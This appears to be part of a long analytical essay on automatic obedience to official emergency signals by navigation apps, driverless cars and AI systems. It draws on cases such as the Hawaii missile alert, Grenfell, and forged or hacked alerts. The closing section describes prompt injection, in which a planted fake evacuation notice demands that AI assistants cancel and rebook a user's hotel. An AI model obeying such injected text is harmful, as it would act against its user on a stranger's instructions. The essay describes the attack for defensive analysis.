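FireGuard, a National Guard programme, uses satellite heat images to map where a fire is burning most intensely, with new maps every 15 to 45 minutes. It is an official source in a sense, but its maps aren't orders. Citygate Associates obtained the maps afterwards and found that the fire had moved a long way west through the mountains between 9:08 and 9:52 p.m. By 1:34 a.m. it was spreading down into Rubio Canyon, directly above Altadena. The commanders didn't have these maps that night, and first recognised the threat to the west at 2:18 a.m.

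The satellites were ahead of the commanders by 44 minutes on the cautious reading and by more than four hours on the generous one. The generous reading benefits from hindsight, because at 9:52 p.m. the fire was also burning hard to the east, and a fire moving across a mountainside doesn't always come down into the town.

The maps could also have made people think they were safe when they weren't. They tracked the main front, which was still about two blocks east of Lake Avenue at 3:53 a.m., when houses west of the avenue had been burning for at least three hours. An app that waited for the mapped front to reach a street would have acted later than the officials did. With up to 45 minutes between images, a fire can also cross a road just after one image and stay off the map until the next, long enough for as many as 900 cars to pass at 20 a minute.

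More frequent images don't necessarily solve this. American weather satellites scan the country about every five minutes, but each pixel of their heat images is more than a mile wide, too coarse to show which side of a street is on fire. Forecasting software can fill some gaps, but according to Citygate, the available models covered burning vegetation, not buildings, and needed regular observations to correct them. Because the aircraft were grounded, there were no such observations.

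People on the ground can be faster. Watch Duty, the app that Reno's sheriff recommended, has staff and volunteers who listen to emergency radio and post what they hear on a map. In principle they could have heard the 2:18 a.m. report when the commanders did, 67 minutes before the order. But radio traffic is hard to interpret, even for the people running the response. At 12:54 a.m. crews reported that the fire was pushing east and asked for more help there. A minute later the deputy reported a burning house in the west. The first report was accurate, but someone who heard only that one would have been misled about where the danger was.

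According to Los Angeles County, the phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media and made some people west of Lake Avenue reluctant to leave. An AI system that relied on popular posts about the fire could easily have repeated the same claim to them.

Emergency callers reported fires west of Lake Avenue from 10:50 p.m., more than four and a half hours before the order, but the county found none of those addresses in the state's records of damaged buildings. The callers may have seen small fires that somebody put out, or mistaken smoke and a distant glow for a nearby fire. An app that told residents to leave because of those calls would have seemed right by morning, but if the wind hadn't turned, it might have emptied a neighbourhood for nothing.

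Traffic data would probably have added little. Streets in Altadena are normally quiet at two in the morning, so empty ones would have given an app almost no information, and a sudden rush of cars would have meant that people were already fleeing.

The Los Angeles County Fire Department has since adopted FireGuard and is testing a service from the satellite company OroraTech that is meant to track fires and blown embers when aircraft can't fly. The department gives no figures for how quickly the service's data arrives or how often it is wrong. A developer would need both figures before letting the data trigger road closures.

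In the meantime, these sources justify a warning or a modest time penalty on routes through a threatened area. If the evidence is wrong, a driver passing through loses only a few minutes. An app shouldn't use such evidence to remove roads or to tell people they are safe because no fire has appeared on the map.

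## What happens when the official signal is wrong

An official signal can reach a machine within seconds and still be wrong. Forgers send some wrong signals, but officials and their software also make mistakes. They raise false alarms, encode sound decisions incorrectly, leave outdated information in place, or give instructions that put people in danger. A machine that obeys automatically will act on these mistakes. How strongly this counts against automatic obedience depends on how much harm each mistake does.

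### How sure a system needs to be

Suppose an app receives an order and must either obey it or ignore it. Let *p* be the chance that the order is right, *H* the harm the app avoids by obeying a right order, and *C* the cost of obeying a wrong one. If the app ignores the order, the expected harm is *pH*. If it obeys, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Obeying is therefore better when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

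Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, so the app should obey when *p* is greater than this threshold:

*C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If ignoring a sound order does 20 times as much harm as obeying a needless one, the threshold is one in 21, as in the earlier example about driverless cars. The table sets *H* at 1,000 and varies *C*. The numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| *C* | What obeying a wrong order might mean | Threshold |
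|---|---|---|
| 1 | A short detour | 0.1% |
| 50 | A night away from home | 4.8% |
| 500 | Staying in a building that is on fire | 33% |
| 1,000 | Something as dangerous as ignoring a right order | 50% |

A navigation app can therefore follow a detour order on very weak evidence. Even if 99 of every 100 detour orders were needless, a driver who followed all 100 would lose 99 units of time on the needless ones and avoid 1,000 units of harm on the other.

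An order to stay inside is different because it can be wrong in two ways. If a chemical cloud drifts away, people who stayed indoors have lost an afternoon. If the danger is inside the building, obeying may kill them. Suppose one wrong order in ten is deadly, with a harm of 500, and the other nine have a harm of 1 each. The average harm is about 51 and the threshold for obeying is about 5%, so obeying still makes sense when nobody knows much about the emergency. Once residents can see flames at the window, the harm from a wrong order is 500, the threshold is a third, and the order is less likely to be right.

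### Instructions that trapped people

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, caught fire on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. Residents had standing advice to "stay put" unless their own flat was on fire. The advice depends on walls and fire doors containing a fire in one flat until crews put it out, as they usually do. At Grenfell, the fire got into the building's combustible outer cladding, climbed to the top and entered other flats through the windows.

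The Grenfell Tower fire began shortly before 1 a.m. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2019, that commanders should have abandoned the "stay put" advice between 1:30 and 1:50. They abandoned it at 2:47. For much of the time in between, emergency operators were still telling callers to stay in their flats.

The advice was sound when the fire was in one kitchen and badly wrong within the hour, but its wording never changed. An AI system that answered emergency calls and had to give the official advice would have kept repeating it until somebody changed its instructions. A system that could weigh what callers told it would have had reason to doubt the advice much sooner. But it might also have got people killed if it had told them to leave, because the tower had only one staircase and smoke was getting into it. The most useful thing it could have done was probably to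 tell the commanders that callers on many floors were describing conditions in which the advice no longer made sense.

The fire in Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, killed 102 people on 8 August 2023. High winds had brought down poles and power lines across the town's roads, and crews had blocked some of the routes out. The Associated Press reported that month that some people who drove around a barricade on the main highway escaped, while others who obeyed the closures got caught in stalled traffic. Maui's police chief, John Pelletier, said officers never stopped anyone from leaving but did try to keep people from driving over live power lines. Hawaiian Electric, the local utility, later said its lines in that part of the island had been without power for more than six hours when the afternoon fire started.

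If the utility was right, the closures protected drivers from a danger that no longer existed while the fire came up behind them. A navigation app that had removed those roads from its routes would have left its users in the same traffic. The accounts of people who got out show that a closure made for one danger can be the wrong instruction when another arrives. They don't prove that everyone should have gone around the barricades, because officers couldn't be sure the lines were dead, and drivers who took a different risk and died left no accounts. An app that had the reason for the closure could have shown a driver fleeing the fire that the road was blocked by fallen lines and not by flames.

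### False alarms

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The state's emergency agency had sent the false alert during a drill. In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018) described the morning's events to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies.

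A supervisor on the night shift called the day shift and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included the sentence "This is not a drill." The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing only that sentence. Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the terminal picked a live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The confirmation prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", was the same for both types. The officer clicked yes, and no colleague had to approve the message.

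A machine receiving this alert could not have told from the message that it was false. The alert came from an authorised agency through the proper gateway. Because the officer had chosen a live template, it presumably also carried the CAP code for an actual alert. The word "exercise" was used only in the phone call.

Most broadcasters and all four national phone carriers passed the alert on within seconds. Neither alerting system lets them question whether an alert is a mistake, as McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. Some broadcasters spared their audiences the false alarm because they hadn't set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, a gap the FCC understood was being corrected. Automatic forwarding is sensible for a relay, because a station can't check whether a missile is coming and a person still decides how to respond. But when a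 car or an app acts on the alert itself, a person no longer makes that decision.

The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which told equipment to stop sending it but didn't remove it from phones or tell people they were safe. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert, partly because the agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert and had to ask FEMA which category of message to use. A program that tracked cancellations might have stopped obeying the alert half an hour before most people knew it was false. In the meantime, people were asking one another whether the threat was real, according to an analysis of that morning's tweets in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*.

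Obeying was still reasonable for somebody at home. A real missile would do enormous harm and sheltering indoors has little downside, so sheltering made sense even if the alert was very unlikely to be real. Stopping a driverless car on a motorway would have required a higher probability of a real missile, because stopping in a traffic lane can kill people whether or not there is one.

Hawaii later required two officers to approve every alert and test. McGinnis thought this rule would have prevented the false alarm, since only one officer had misunderstood the drill. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* also concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the long delay in correcting it.

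#### Los Angeles, January 2025

On 9 January 2025, two days after the Eaton Fire began, Los Angeles County made a mistake that two officers would not have caught. Staff wanted to alert people in Calabasas, Agoura Hills and the West Hills neighbourhood, near the new Kenneth Fire. At 3:56 p.m. the message went to nearly 10 million people, according to the county's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025). LAist reported that it reached Long Beach and Catalina Island, which is more than 20 miles out to sea.

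The staff had drawn the right area. The shape never reached the federal gateway, and the Genasys software didn't warn them that it was missing, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). Without a shape, the alert went to the whole county. The alert format, CAP, makes the shape optional, so it would not have stopped this. The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later.

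Nobody has publicly settled why the shape disappeared. Genasys blamed a network disruption, but its chief executive, Richard Danforth, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the company had never been able to reproduce the error and didn't know whether its software was at fault. Garcia's report suggested that the county's reviewers look into the false alert, but their review of the January fires left it out. One reason the county gave, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, was that Garcia's report had already dealt with it.

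A routing app that automatically obeyed the alert would have treated all of Los Angeles County as an evacuation zone. It would have directed traffic out of a county of 10 million people, who had no obvious place to go, and onto roads that people fleeing real fires needed. But the chance that an alert is right can differ from one street to the next, and an app that dismissed this one as absurd would have failed the residents of West Hills, for whom it was correct.

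Genasys now warns its users when an alert is about to go to an entire county, and a navigation company could apply the same check to the alerts it receives. An evacuation order for 10 million people is so rare that it is much more likely than an ordinary order to be a mistake. The app could show the message everywhere but change routes only near a known fire until someone had checked which area the order was meant to cover.

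Developers would also have to decide whether the message was an order or a warning. The county's statement called it an "evacuation order" in one sentence and a "warning" in the next. A program that blocks roads for an order but only displays a notice for a warning would have responded very differently depending on which word it received.

#### The earthquake that five sensors detected

On 4 December 2025, phones in California and Nevada received an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The alert came from ShakeAlert, the early warning system run by the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS). ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that it was the system's first "through and through" false alert.

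ShakeAlert checks for matching readings from several sensors, and this time five seemed to match. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three stations gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise.

The first three stations shared a fault, so their readings weren't three independent pieces of evidence. If each station had a one in 1,000 chance of misreading in any given second, and the failures were independent, all five would misread together about once in 32 million years. If three of them depended on one link that failed just as often, all five would misread together about once in 32 years.

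The same problem affects an app that checks a road closure against a second source. If both sources took the closure from the same county file, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the road is closed.

USGS is changing how its software handles false triggers while trying to keep alerts extremely fast. It can tolerate some false alarms when the response is as minor as slowing a BART train.

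### Correct decisions, wrong data

In 2021 Oxfordshire County Council put bollards and other barriers in some residential streets in Oxford to keep out through traffic. It submitted data on the barriers to a system that Google Maps uses. Google Maps and TomTom then showed dozens of streets in the east of the city as closed, some until March 2022, according to the BBC's *Oxford Low Traffic Neighbourhoods*. Only a small number of roads had barriers, and Tim Bearder, the councillor in charge of highways, said, "It's all open as normal."

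The BBC doesn't explain the glitch. It may have happened because a bollard blocks a single point, while a closure in a navigation feed usually covers a stretch of street. Drivers can enter a street with a bollard halfway along from either end, but they can't drive all the way through. If someone records the whole street as closed, the app stops routing drivers to the houses on it as well as through it.

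Obedience makes this kind of error worse, because the council had made a decision about those streets and had sent the data itself. A driver could see that the street was open and ignore the app, but a driverless taxi bound to obey closures might have refused for nine months to collect anyone who lived there. Waze suspends a closure when many cars drive through it, which would probably have caught the mistake on the busier streets within hours.

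In Iceland, Google Maps showed the road between Reykjavik and its main airport as closed when roadworks had only lowered the speed limit, and sent travellers on a long detour through Krýsuvík, according to Iceland Monitor's *Google Maps error says Reykjanesbraut is closed*. The outlet left open whether Google or unclear information from the road agency was to blame. The agency sent Google the correct information, but the map still showed the closure when the outlet checked.

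A fairly simple safeguard against that delay would be to let an agency that can close a road in an app within minutes reopen it just as fast. Wrongly reopening a road can put someone in danger, so the company might want to verify who sent the correction, but it shouldn't need to wait for a second opinion about a speed limit.

### Old signals that stay in force

In the days after the Kenneth Fire mistake, phones in Los Angeles County kept receiving alerts that were no longer active. The county's emergency staff checked their own software and an outside tracking service and found nothing to cancel. 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* reports that an official wrote in an email that all efforts to stop the alerts had so far failed. The Long Beach Post (2025) reported that another erroneous message meant for the Kenneth Fire area went out the following day.

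In an April 2025 letter to Congressman Robert Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) passed on an early theory that phone equipment had lost power with messages still in its memory and sent them when the power returned. In May, his office reported that downed cell towers were not the cause and blamed technical problems such as overloaded networks, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers. Some of the repeated alerts came from other authorities, which suggests that the county's software wasn't the cause. The county has since added the date and time to the text of its alerts.

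A person who got one of these alerts could not easily tell that it was old. A program that read the original CAP messages and tracked cancellations should be better at this.

Unofficial reports also go out of date. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* that in October 2026, Google Maps users found reports of crashes and other hazards staying on the map for hours or days. These reports come from drivers and normally disappear unless another driver confirms them. An official closure in Waze, by contrast, stays up until it expires unless enough cars drive through it.

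The same threshold determines how long an app should trust an old signal. Suppose a road closure is 95% likely to be right when the sheriff enters it, and the chance that it is still right halves every day. If an unnecessary detour does 1 unit of harm and driving into the fire does 1,000, the app should keep obeying for about ten days. If obeying wrongly does 500 units of harm instead, because the closed road may be somebody's way out, the app should stop after a day and a half unless someone renews the order. A single expiry time will therefore be too long for some uses of a signal and too short for others.

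### When everyone obeys the same mistake

On 29 May 2025, at the start of a holiday weekend, Google Maps showed main roads across much of Germany as closed when they were open. The false closures also appeared in parts of Belgium and the Netherlands and lasted about two hours, according to Thubron (2025) in *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*. So many drivers switched to smaller roads that those roads jammed, while the motorways were probably quieter than usual. People rang the police to ask what had happened, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025).

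Google attributed the closures to a "technical issue" without elaborating. No authority is known to have sent them, so this wasn't a case of obeying officials, but it shows what can happen when many drivers follow the same wrong signal. An automatic duty to obey would produce the same situation if a government sent the wrong signal.

The delay from a detour grows with the number of cars, but the threshold rule treats it as fixed. Suppose the smaller road adds five minutes when it is empty and can carry 20 cars a minute. If an app sends 30 cars a minute down it for two hours, the queue grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 1,200. The last driver to join waits an hour and the average driver about half an hour, so the average delay from obeying is about 35 minutes instead of 5.

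Suppose the reported closure is for roadworks, and a driver who ignores a real one loses 20 minutes reaching the barrier and turning back. For one car, the threshold is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. If everyone is diverted, the jam raises it to 35 ÷ 55, or about 64%. A company that guides millions of drivers therefore needs to be far surer that a routine closure is real than one driver with a paper map does. For a fire, with *H* at 1,000, the jam raises the threshold only from 0.5% to about 3%.

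Navigation apps may also make these jams more likely. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic in three cities using routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. As more drivers followed an app, the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads. The simulations covered only ordinary traffic, but a false closure on one of those roads would presumably divert more people than it would have before these apps.

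A driver in Germany who doubted Google Maps could open Apple Maps or Waze, which both showed the motorways as open. Google also owns Waze, so even two products from the same company can be a useful check on each other if they handle data differently. A law that made every app use the same official feed would remove this check on official errors, because a false closure in the feed would appear in every app.

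### Steering some of the traffic

Google has tested a gentler way of redirecting drivers. In an experiment published in *Nature Cities*, it picked roughly 100 congested stretches of road in each of ten American cities and made its routing software penalize them, so that the software preferred other routes with similar travel times. This is the same method as the penalty of *p* minutes described earlier for threatened areas. For six months, the software alternated daily between the new routing and the old (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*).

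Under 2% of trips got a different route. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that took the extra cars. These are small gains, and they come from Google engineers testing Google's product. But switching the routing on and off across a whole city is a good design, because the results also include drivers on the same roads who weren't using the app.

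The experiment matters for emergencies mainly because the roads that took the extra traffic didn't clog up. Google moved a few drivers onto many roads, while the false closures in Germany moved a great many drivers onto the nearest ones. If an app spread a detour over several roads, the detour would do much less damage, whether or not it was necessary.

The method has limits in a real emergency. The test used only alternatives of about the same length, and a mountain town may have no second road, let alone five. The test also never required the method to clear a road completely. If a roadworks closure seemed doubtful, an app could divert most drivers, let a few continue, and use their speeds to find out whether the road was open. Doing the same with a reported wildfire would mean letting some drivers continue toward a possible fire to find out whether it was there.

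### What the rule leaves out

The rule allows only two choices, but an app can also show the signal, ask the driver or wait a minute for confirmation. Waiting is often best when either choice could kill someone if it's wrong and better information is coming. Waiting was a terrible choice at Grenfell, where the instruction stayed the same even though better information kept arriving.

It also needs a value for *p*, and nobody seems to publish how often official closures, warnings and orders turn out to be wrong. This hardly matters for a short detour, because the app should follow an official signal unless such signals are wrong more than 999 times in 1,000, and no authority is that unreliable. For an order to stay inside a building, the answer might change if *p* were 20% instead of 50%, so the developer would need evidence that doesn't exist. This is a reason to automate responses that do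 little harm if the signal is wrong, and to leave people a way to refuse those that could do serious harm.

False alarms also do lasting harm. McGinnis warned that they can shake the public's trust in alerts. After the Kenneth Fire mistake, officials asked people not to delete their alert app. If one in 100 people who received the mistaken alert had turned off local alerts, about 100,000 people would have missed the next one. Weighing each order separately leaves out this loss of trust, so it can favour obeying a long series of poor signals until people stop paying attention to the good ones.

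The risk of error can also make officials hesitate to issue orders. Steven Kuhr, a former emergency management director for New York state, told ProPublica that there is "a certain reluctance to send emergency messages out", and others in the profession have lost their jobs over alarms that proved unnecessary. In July 2025, officials in Kerr County, Texas, failed to warn people adequately of a flash flood that reached summer camps full of children. If every order also stopped cars and changed routes across a whole county, a mistake would be more embarrassing and more expensive, so a nervous official might wait longer before sending one. That delay could easily exceed the time automatic obedience saves. Companies can reduce the pressure on officials by making corrections take effect quickly, and legislators can reduce it by deciding beforehand who is to blame for an error.

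A low threshold also makes deliberate abuse easier. If an app will divert traffic on a 0.1% chance that a message is right, anyone can empty a road by sending a false message that is only very slightly believable.

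## Forged and hijacked signals

Forged alerts used to do little harm unless people believed them. When machines obey alerts automatically, a forger only has to get the software to accept a message, and can predict what the machines will do. With a forged alert, a thief could clear a street of driverless cars and most drivers who use a navigation app.

The threshold rule in the previous section treats the chance that an order is right as fixed, but that chance depends partly on how machines respond to orders. Suppose an app receives 1,000 genuine road closures a year and one forgery, so a closure is 99.9% likely to be genuine. If the app's obedience attracts another 999 forgeries, the figure falls to 50%. Under the rule, the app should still obey a closure that causes only a short detour, because such an order needs only a 0.1% chance of being right. Obeying is reasonable in each case, but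 an app that always does so lets forgers divert traffic 1,000 times a year.

Giving closures less weight wouldn't help much, because the app would also start ignoring real ones. It is better to block forgeries before the app processes them. If a check blocked 99 of every 100, ten of the 1,000 forgeries would get through, and a closure would again be 99% likely to be genuine.

### Attacks on broadcasts and sirens

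The known attacks have frightened or offended people and tied up emergency lines, but none is known to have moved a fleet of cars. In 2013 intruders broke into American broadcasters' systems and announced a zombie attack. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) reports that others got into a cable company's alert equipment and sent subscribers in Jefferson County, Washington, false alerts about a "radiological hazard". Viewers could dismiss the zombie alert as a joke, but a program that read only the alert's codes would have missed the absurdity. Even a person might have believed the radiation alert.

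Late on Friday 7 April 2017, hackers set off all 156 sirens in an emergency network in Dallas, Texas. The city took nearly two hours to silence them, Morris (2017) reported in *Hackers Set Off Emergency Sirens Across Dallas*. Many residents reportedly rang 911 because they feared a violent attack. About 4,400 calls came in between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., according to the Associated Press' *Not so silent night* (2017). The city usually gets about half that many in the eight hours from 11 p.m., or between four and five a minute. In the 15 minutes after midnight it got about 800, or 53 a minute, and callers waited up to six minutes.

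A six-minute wait can be fatal when someone has stopped breathing. Residents couldn't tell from the sirens what the supposed danger was, so it was sensible to call and ask, but their calls held up those about real emergencies. If driverless cars had treated the sirens as an order to pull over, they could also have blocked streets for two hours.

Cruder attacks hit several radio stations in 2025. On 23 November, intruders replaced a Houston sports station's live commentary on an American football game with racist messages, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* reported that stations in Texas and Virginia also aired false alert tones, including the signal that normally introduces warnings of tornadoes and earthquakes. The attackers had found remote-controlled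 equipment that its owners hadn't properly secured.

The Houston station's manager said a power outage had damaged transmission equipment the day before. In Richmond, Virginia, the attackers took over a public radio station's backup audio. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but stations rely on backup equipment most during a disaster, when false alerts can do the most harm.

An intruder at one station may also reach the audiences of others. American broadcasters and cable companies carry warnings through the Emergency Alert System. In its older part, stations monitor one another's broadcasts and automatically relay alerts that carry the right codes, so some could pass on a false alert.

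The FCC had urged stations to secure their equipment in 2020, 2022 and 2025, but successful attacks continued into 2026. In June 2026 the FCC required stations to replace default passwords with strong ones, install security updates promptly, and keep the equipment behind a firewall or on a separate network. It put the cost at no more than $26 million a year across about 25,800 broadcasters and cable and satellite operators, or roughly $1,000 each. Many stations apparently lacked these very basic precautions. In a national test in October 2023, about 23% of the alert devices had outdated software or no longer received regular updates.

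### Forged phone alerts in a laboratory

A 2019 experiment at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that someone could forge the emergency alerts sent to phones. *This is Your President Speaking*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, examined presidential alerts, which phone owners can't turn off. The false missile alert in Hawaii had prompted some of the team to ask how secure such messages were. They concluded that the connection from the government to cell towers was reasonably secure, but the connection from the towers to phones was not.

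According to University of Colorado Boulder's *National emergency alerts potentially vulnerable to attack* (2019), a forged alert could reach about 90% of the phones in an area the size of the university's football stadium, possibly tens of thousands of people. The team sent forged alerts only to phones inside shielded boxes, and estimated the reach in the stadium from a mixture of measurements and simulation, as one of the researchers told Gizmodo. The study is therefore strong evidence that a phone will display a forged alert, but weaker evidence about how many phones an attacker could reach. The team told the government and the phone companies about its findings before publishing.

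Nobody has reported a successful attack of this kind outside a laboratory. The FCC cited the lack of reports in June 2026 when it decided against new security rules for phone alerts. It also left the problem of fake cell towers to an international standards group, which last published a study of it in 2023. An industry body had questioned whether such an attack could realistically succeed.

The FCC's reasoning is fair as long as a forged phone alert can only frighten the people in a stadium. It would be much weaker if cars and apps acted on phone alerts, because attackers would then have more to gain from forging them than they did in the years when nobody tried. This is another reason for developers to use FEMA's signed feed instead.

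### When the alerts stop

In November 2025 the criminal group INC Ransom attacked CodeRED, a commercial service that many American cities and counties used to send emergency messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports that the group said it got in on 1 November and encrypted the service's files on 10 November, after ransom talks failed. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US* reports that agencies in many states could no longer send emergency notifications through CodeRED.

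The breach doesn't seem to have led to any forged alerts, but the response to it cut off genuine senders. IPAWS, the federal gateway, disconnected authorities that used CodeRED to write their alerts as a precaution, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025). This was reasonable, because an intruder inside CodeRED might have been able to send alerts in a county's name. But it meant a county could lose both its own notification service and its access to the federal system in the same week.

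Two weeks after the shutdown, Beltrami County, Minnesota, was telling residents to look for emergency information on its website and on the Facebook pages of its sheriff and emergency office. The county acknowledged in *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) that losing IPAWS limited how quickly agencies could send warnings. The vendor had to restore the service from 31 March backups, so some user accounts were missing.

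An app required to obey official signals would have received no signals from such a county through IPAWS, even during a fire. If its designers had assumed that an area without an order was safe, it would have routed people as usual. A developer should therefore monitor whether each authority's channel is working, and tell users when it isn't.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is the main defence against a forger who has no official account. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash, and encrypts it with a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the fingerprint and compare it with one computed from the message as it arrived. Changing a street name on the way would make the two differ. If they match, the message came from a holder of the private key, and nobody has altered it since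 it was signed.

IPAWS requires signatures, but American broadcasting rules let a station air a CAP message that has no signature, although it must reject one whose signature is invalid. When the FCC wrote that rule in 2018, many state and local authorities weren't yet signing their alerts. More than 2,000 authorities now use IPAWS, and the FCC has proposed that stations reject unsigned CAP messages. A company that builds a car or an app can already refuse to act on unsigned alerts.

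Signatures can also block real alerts, for example when a key has expired. In the 2023 national test, 23 of 20,682 participants, or about one in 900, reported a problem with the signature. That rate is low, but it may be higher in a real disaster, which can cut the internet connection that equipment needs to fetch renewed keys.

The older broadcast alerts are harder to sign because they travel as sound. An advisory group calculated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to an alert, and each station that relays the alert might have to add its own signature. Over a chain of five stations, the delay could reach 43 seconds. A delay that long hardly matters for an evacuation that will take hours, but the train in the earlier earthquake example had only 13 seconds of warning.

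Somebody could also record a genuine evacuation order and send it again a month later, and its signature would still be valid. Software can catch this by checking the expiry time and refusing any message whose identification number it has already handled. Phones suppress duplicate alerts in a similar way, but this can fail when networks give the same alert different numbers. The FCC found that one carrier used different numbers on each generation of its network, and thinks this may have caused some of the repeated alerts during the Los Angeles fires.

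### When the account is real

Checking an order's signature won't detect a thief using a genuine account. If somebody steals an emergency manager's password and logs in, the software signs the false order as it would a real one. Such theft is a realistic worry because INC Ransom published screenshots from CodeRED that appeared to include customers' passwords in readable form.

With more than 2,000 authorities, thefts are likely even if each one is careful. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of its account in a given year. The chance that at least one does is:

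1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The real rate may be much lower or higher, but the system can't depend on nobody ever losing a password, so it has to limit what one account can do. An app should accept an evacuation order for Reno from the authorities responsible for Reno and reject one from a county in Florida. A thief with one county's password could then disrupt only that county.

Limits on area and duration reduce the harm further. Suppose driverless cars make 20 trips a minute through a district. A forged order that lapses after 30 minutes disrupts 600 trips, while one that lasts a day disrupts 28,800. But evacuations can last for days, and busy officials don't want to renew an order every half hour. A company could obey any properly signed order for a short time, and for longer once someone has confirmed it through a second channel.

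The channel used to confirm an order has to be independent of the one that delivered it. If an employee calls the number in a suspicious message, the forger may answer, so the company and the agency need to agree on a number beforehand. A confirmation sent through the same vendor as the order is also unreliable if an intruder controls the vendor's systems. During the CodeRED attack, a call to the county's dispatch centre would have been a much better check than another message through CodeRED.

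Officials must also be able to cancel a false order quickly, including one they never sent. But cancellations need at least as strong a check as orders, because a forged cancellation may be more dangerous than a forged order. A forged road closure usually causes a detour, while a forged cancellation during a wildfire could reopen a road that leads into the fire. If a cancellation looks doubtful, the app can keep avoiding the road while an employee calls the agency, unless someone needs that road to escape.

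### Two minutes to check a message in California

California has given companies little guidance on any of this. Section 38751 accepts geofencing messages sent by "commonly available communication methods", and in the text FindLaw reproduces, its definition of these messages doesn't mention the sender. A separate clause allows emergency response officials to issue them, and the two-minute limit starts when the company receives one.

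A court would probably read the clauses together and decide that a forged message creates no duty. That doesn't help an employee who gets a text message about a gas leak from an unfamiliar number. The company misses the deadline if the message is real and the employee spends five minutes checking it, but the section imposes no penalty for obeying a forged one. The company's safest course is therefore to obey without checking, which helps forgers.

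The requirement to accept common methods is sensible, because a captain at a fire shouldn't have to remember a password for each robotaxi company's website, and small fire departments may have no special software. But an ordinary text message or phone call carries no signature, and the section's list of officials is open-ended, so a company can't check the sender against a fixed list of agencies.

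The emergency telephone line has the same weakness, because the section doesn't explain how the person who answers should verify the caller's identity before stopping or moving a car.

The California DMV also matched its definition of a geofencing message to the statute. If the DMV had required an authentication procedure, the requirement might have drawn the same objection as its draft ban, that it went beyond the law. That may be a reason to put such a requirement in the statute itself.

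Some commenters on the draft warned that publishing instructions for overriding a car by hand could lead to misuse. The department limited the requirement to cars that have such an override, but still expects companies with those cars to explain the override in their plans for first responders.

Two existing rules could help close the gap. A company could use the 30-business-day set-up period to agree on a telephone number, a code or a secure website with each agency. The section doesn't prevent this, although it is unclear whether the company could then ignore an ordinary text message from a real captain. A company applying for a driverless testing permit must also describe its evidence on cybersecurity, so the DMV could ask how it authenticates geofencing messages.

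The rule that orders expire automatically, which SFMTA (2025) requested to save dispatchers' time, also improves security. A forged order has no issuing agency to clear it, so under the DMV's draft it might have stayed in force until somebody realised that no official had sent it. The forger can still choose how long the order lasts, because California sets no maximum. The federal bill would cap a notice at 72 hours.

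Two minutes should be long enough for a simple check. An employee could call the dispatch centre on the agreed number and, if nobody has answered after 90 seconds, direct the fleet to avoid the area anyway. The company could keep calling and lift the restriction if the centre said it hadn't sent the message. Obeying before checking is riskier when the order is to leave an area, since a forger could use it to push hundreds of cars onto the same few streets. Nobody seems to have publicly reported any geofencing message in California, forged or genuine.

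### AI agents that read alerts as text

An AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as booking a trip) can be vulnerable even if nobody breaks into its systems. The model receives its user's request and the web pages it looks up as one stream of text. It has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in the stream reliably separates the user's instructions from a stranger's. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the agent will mistake for an instruction and places it where the agent will read it.

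Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel near Lake Tahoe. One page it reads contains a false notice that the county has ordered all visitors to leave, followed by a demand that assistants cancel existing bookings and pay for rooms elsewhere. A person might wonder why an evacuation notice was addressed to software, but an agent trained to obey emergency orders promptly might cancel any booking the user already has.

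Emergency text suits this kind of attack because it gives a reason to act at once and skip the usual confirmation. A duty to obey would make fake orders more effective, unless it covered only messages the agent had authenticated. In tests, security researchers have repeatedly induced agents to follow planted text, and printed signs have misled experimental vehicles that use similar models. Developers can train models to resist, but an attacker can easily try many wordings. If a model resisted 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

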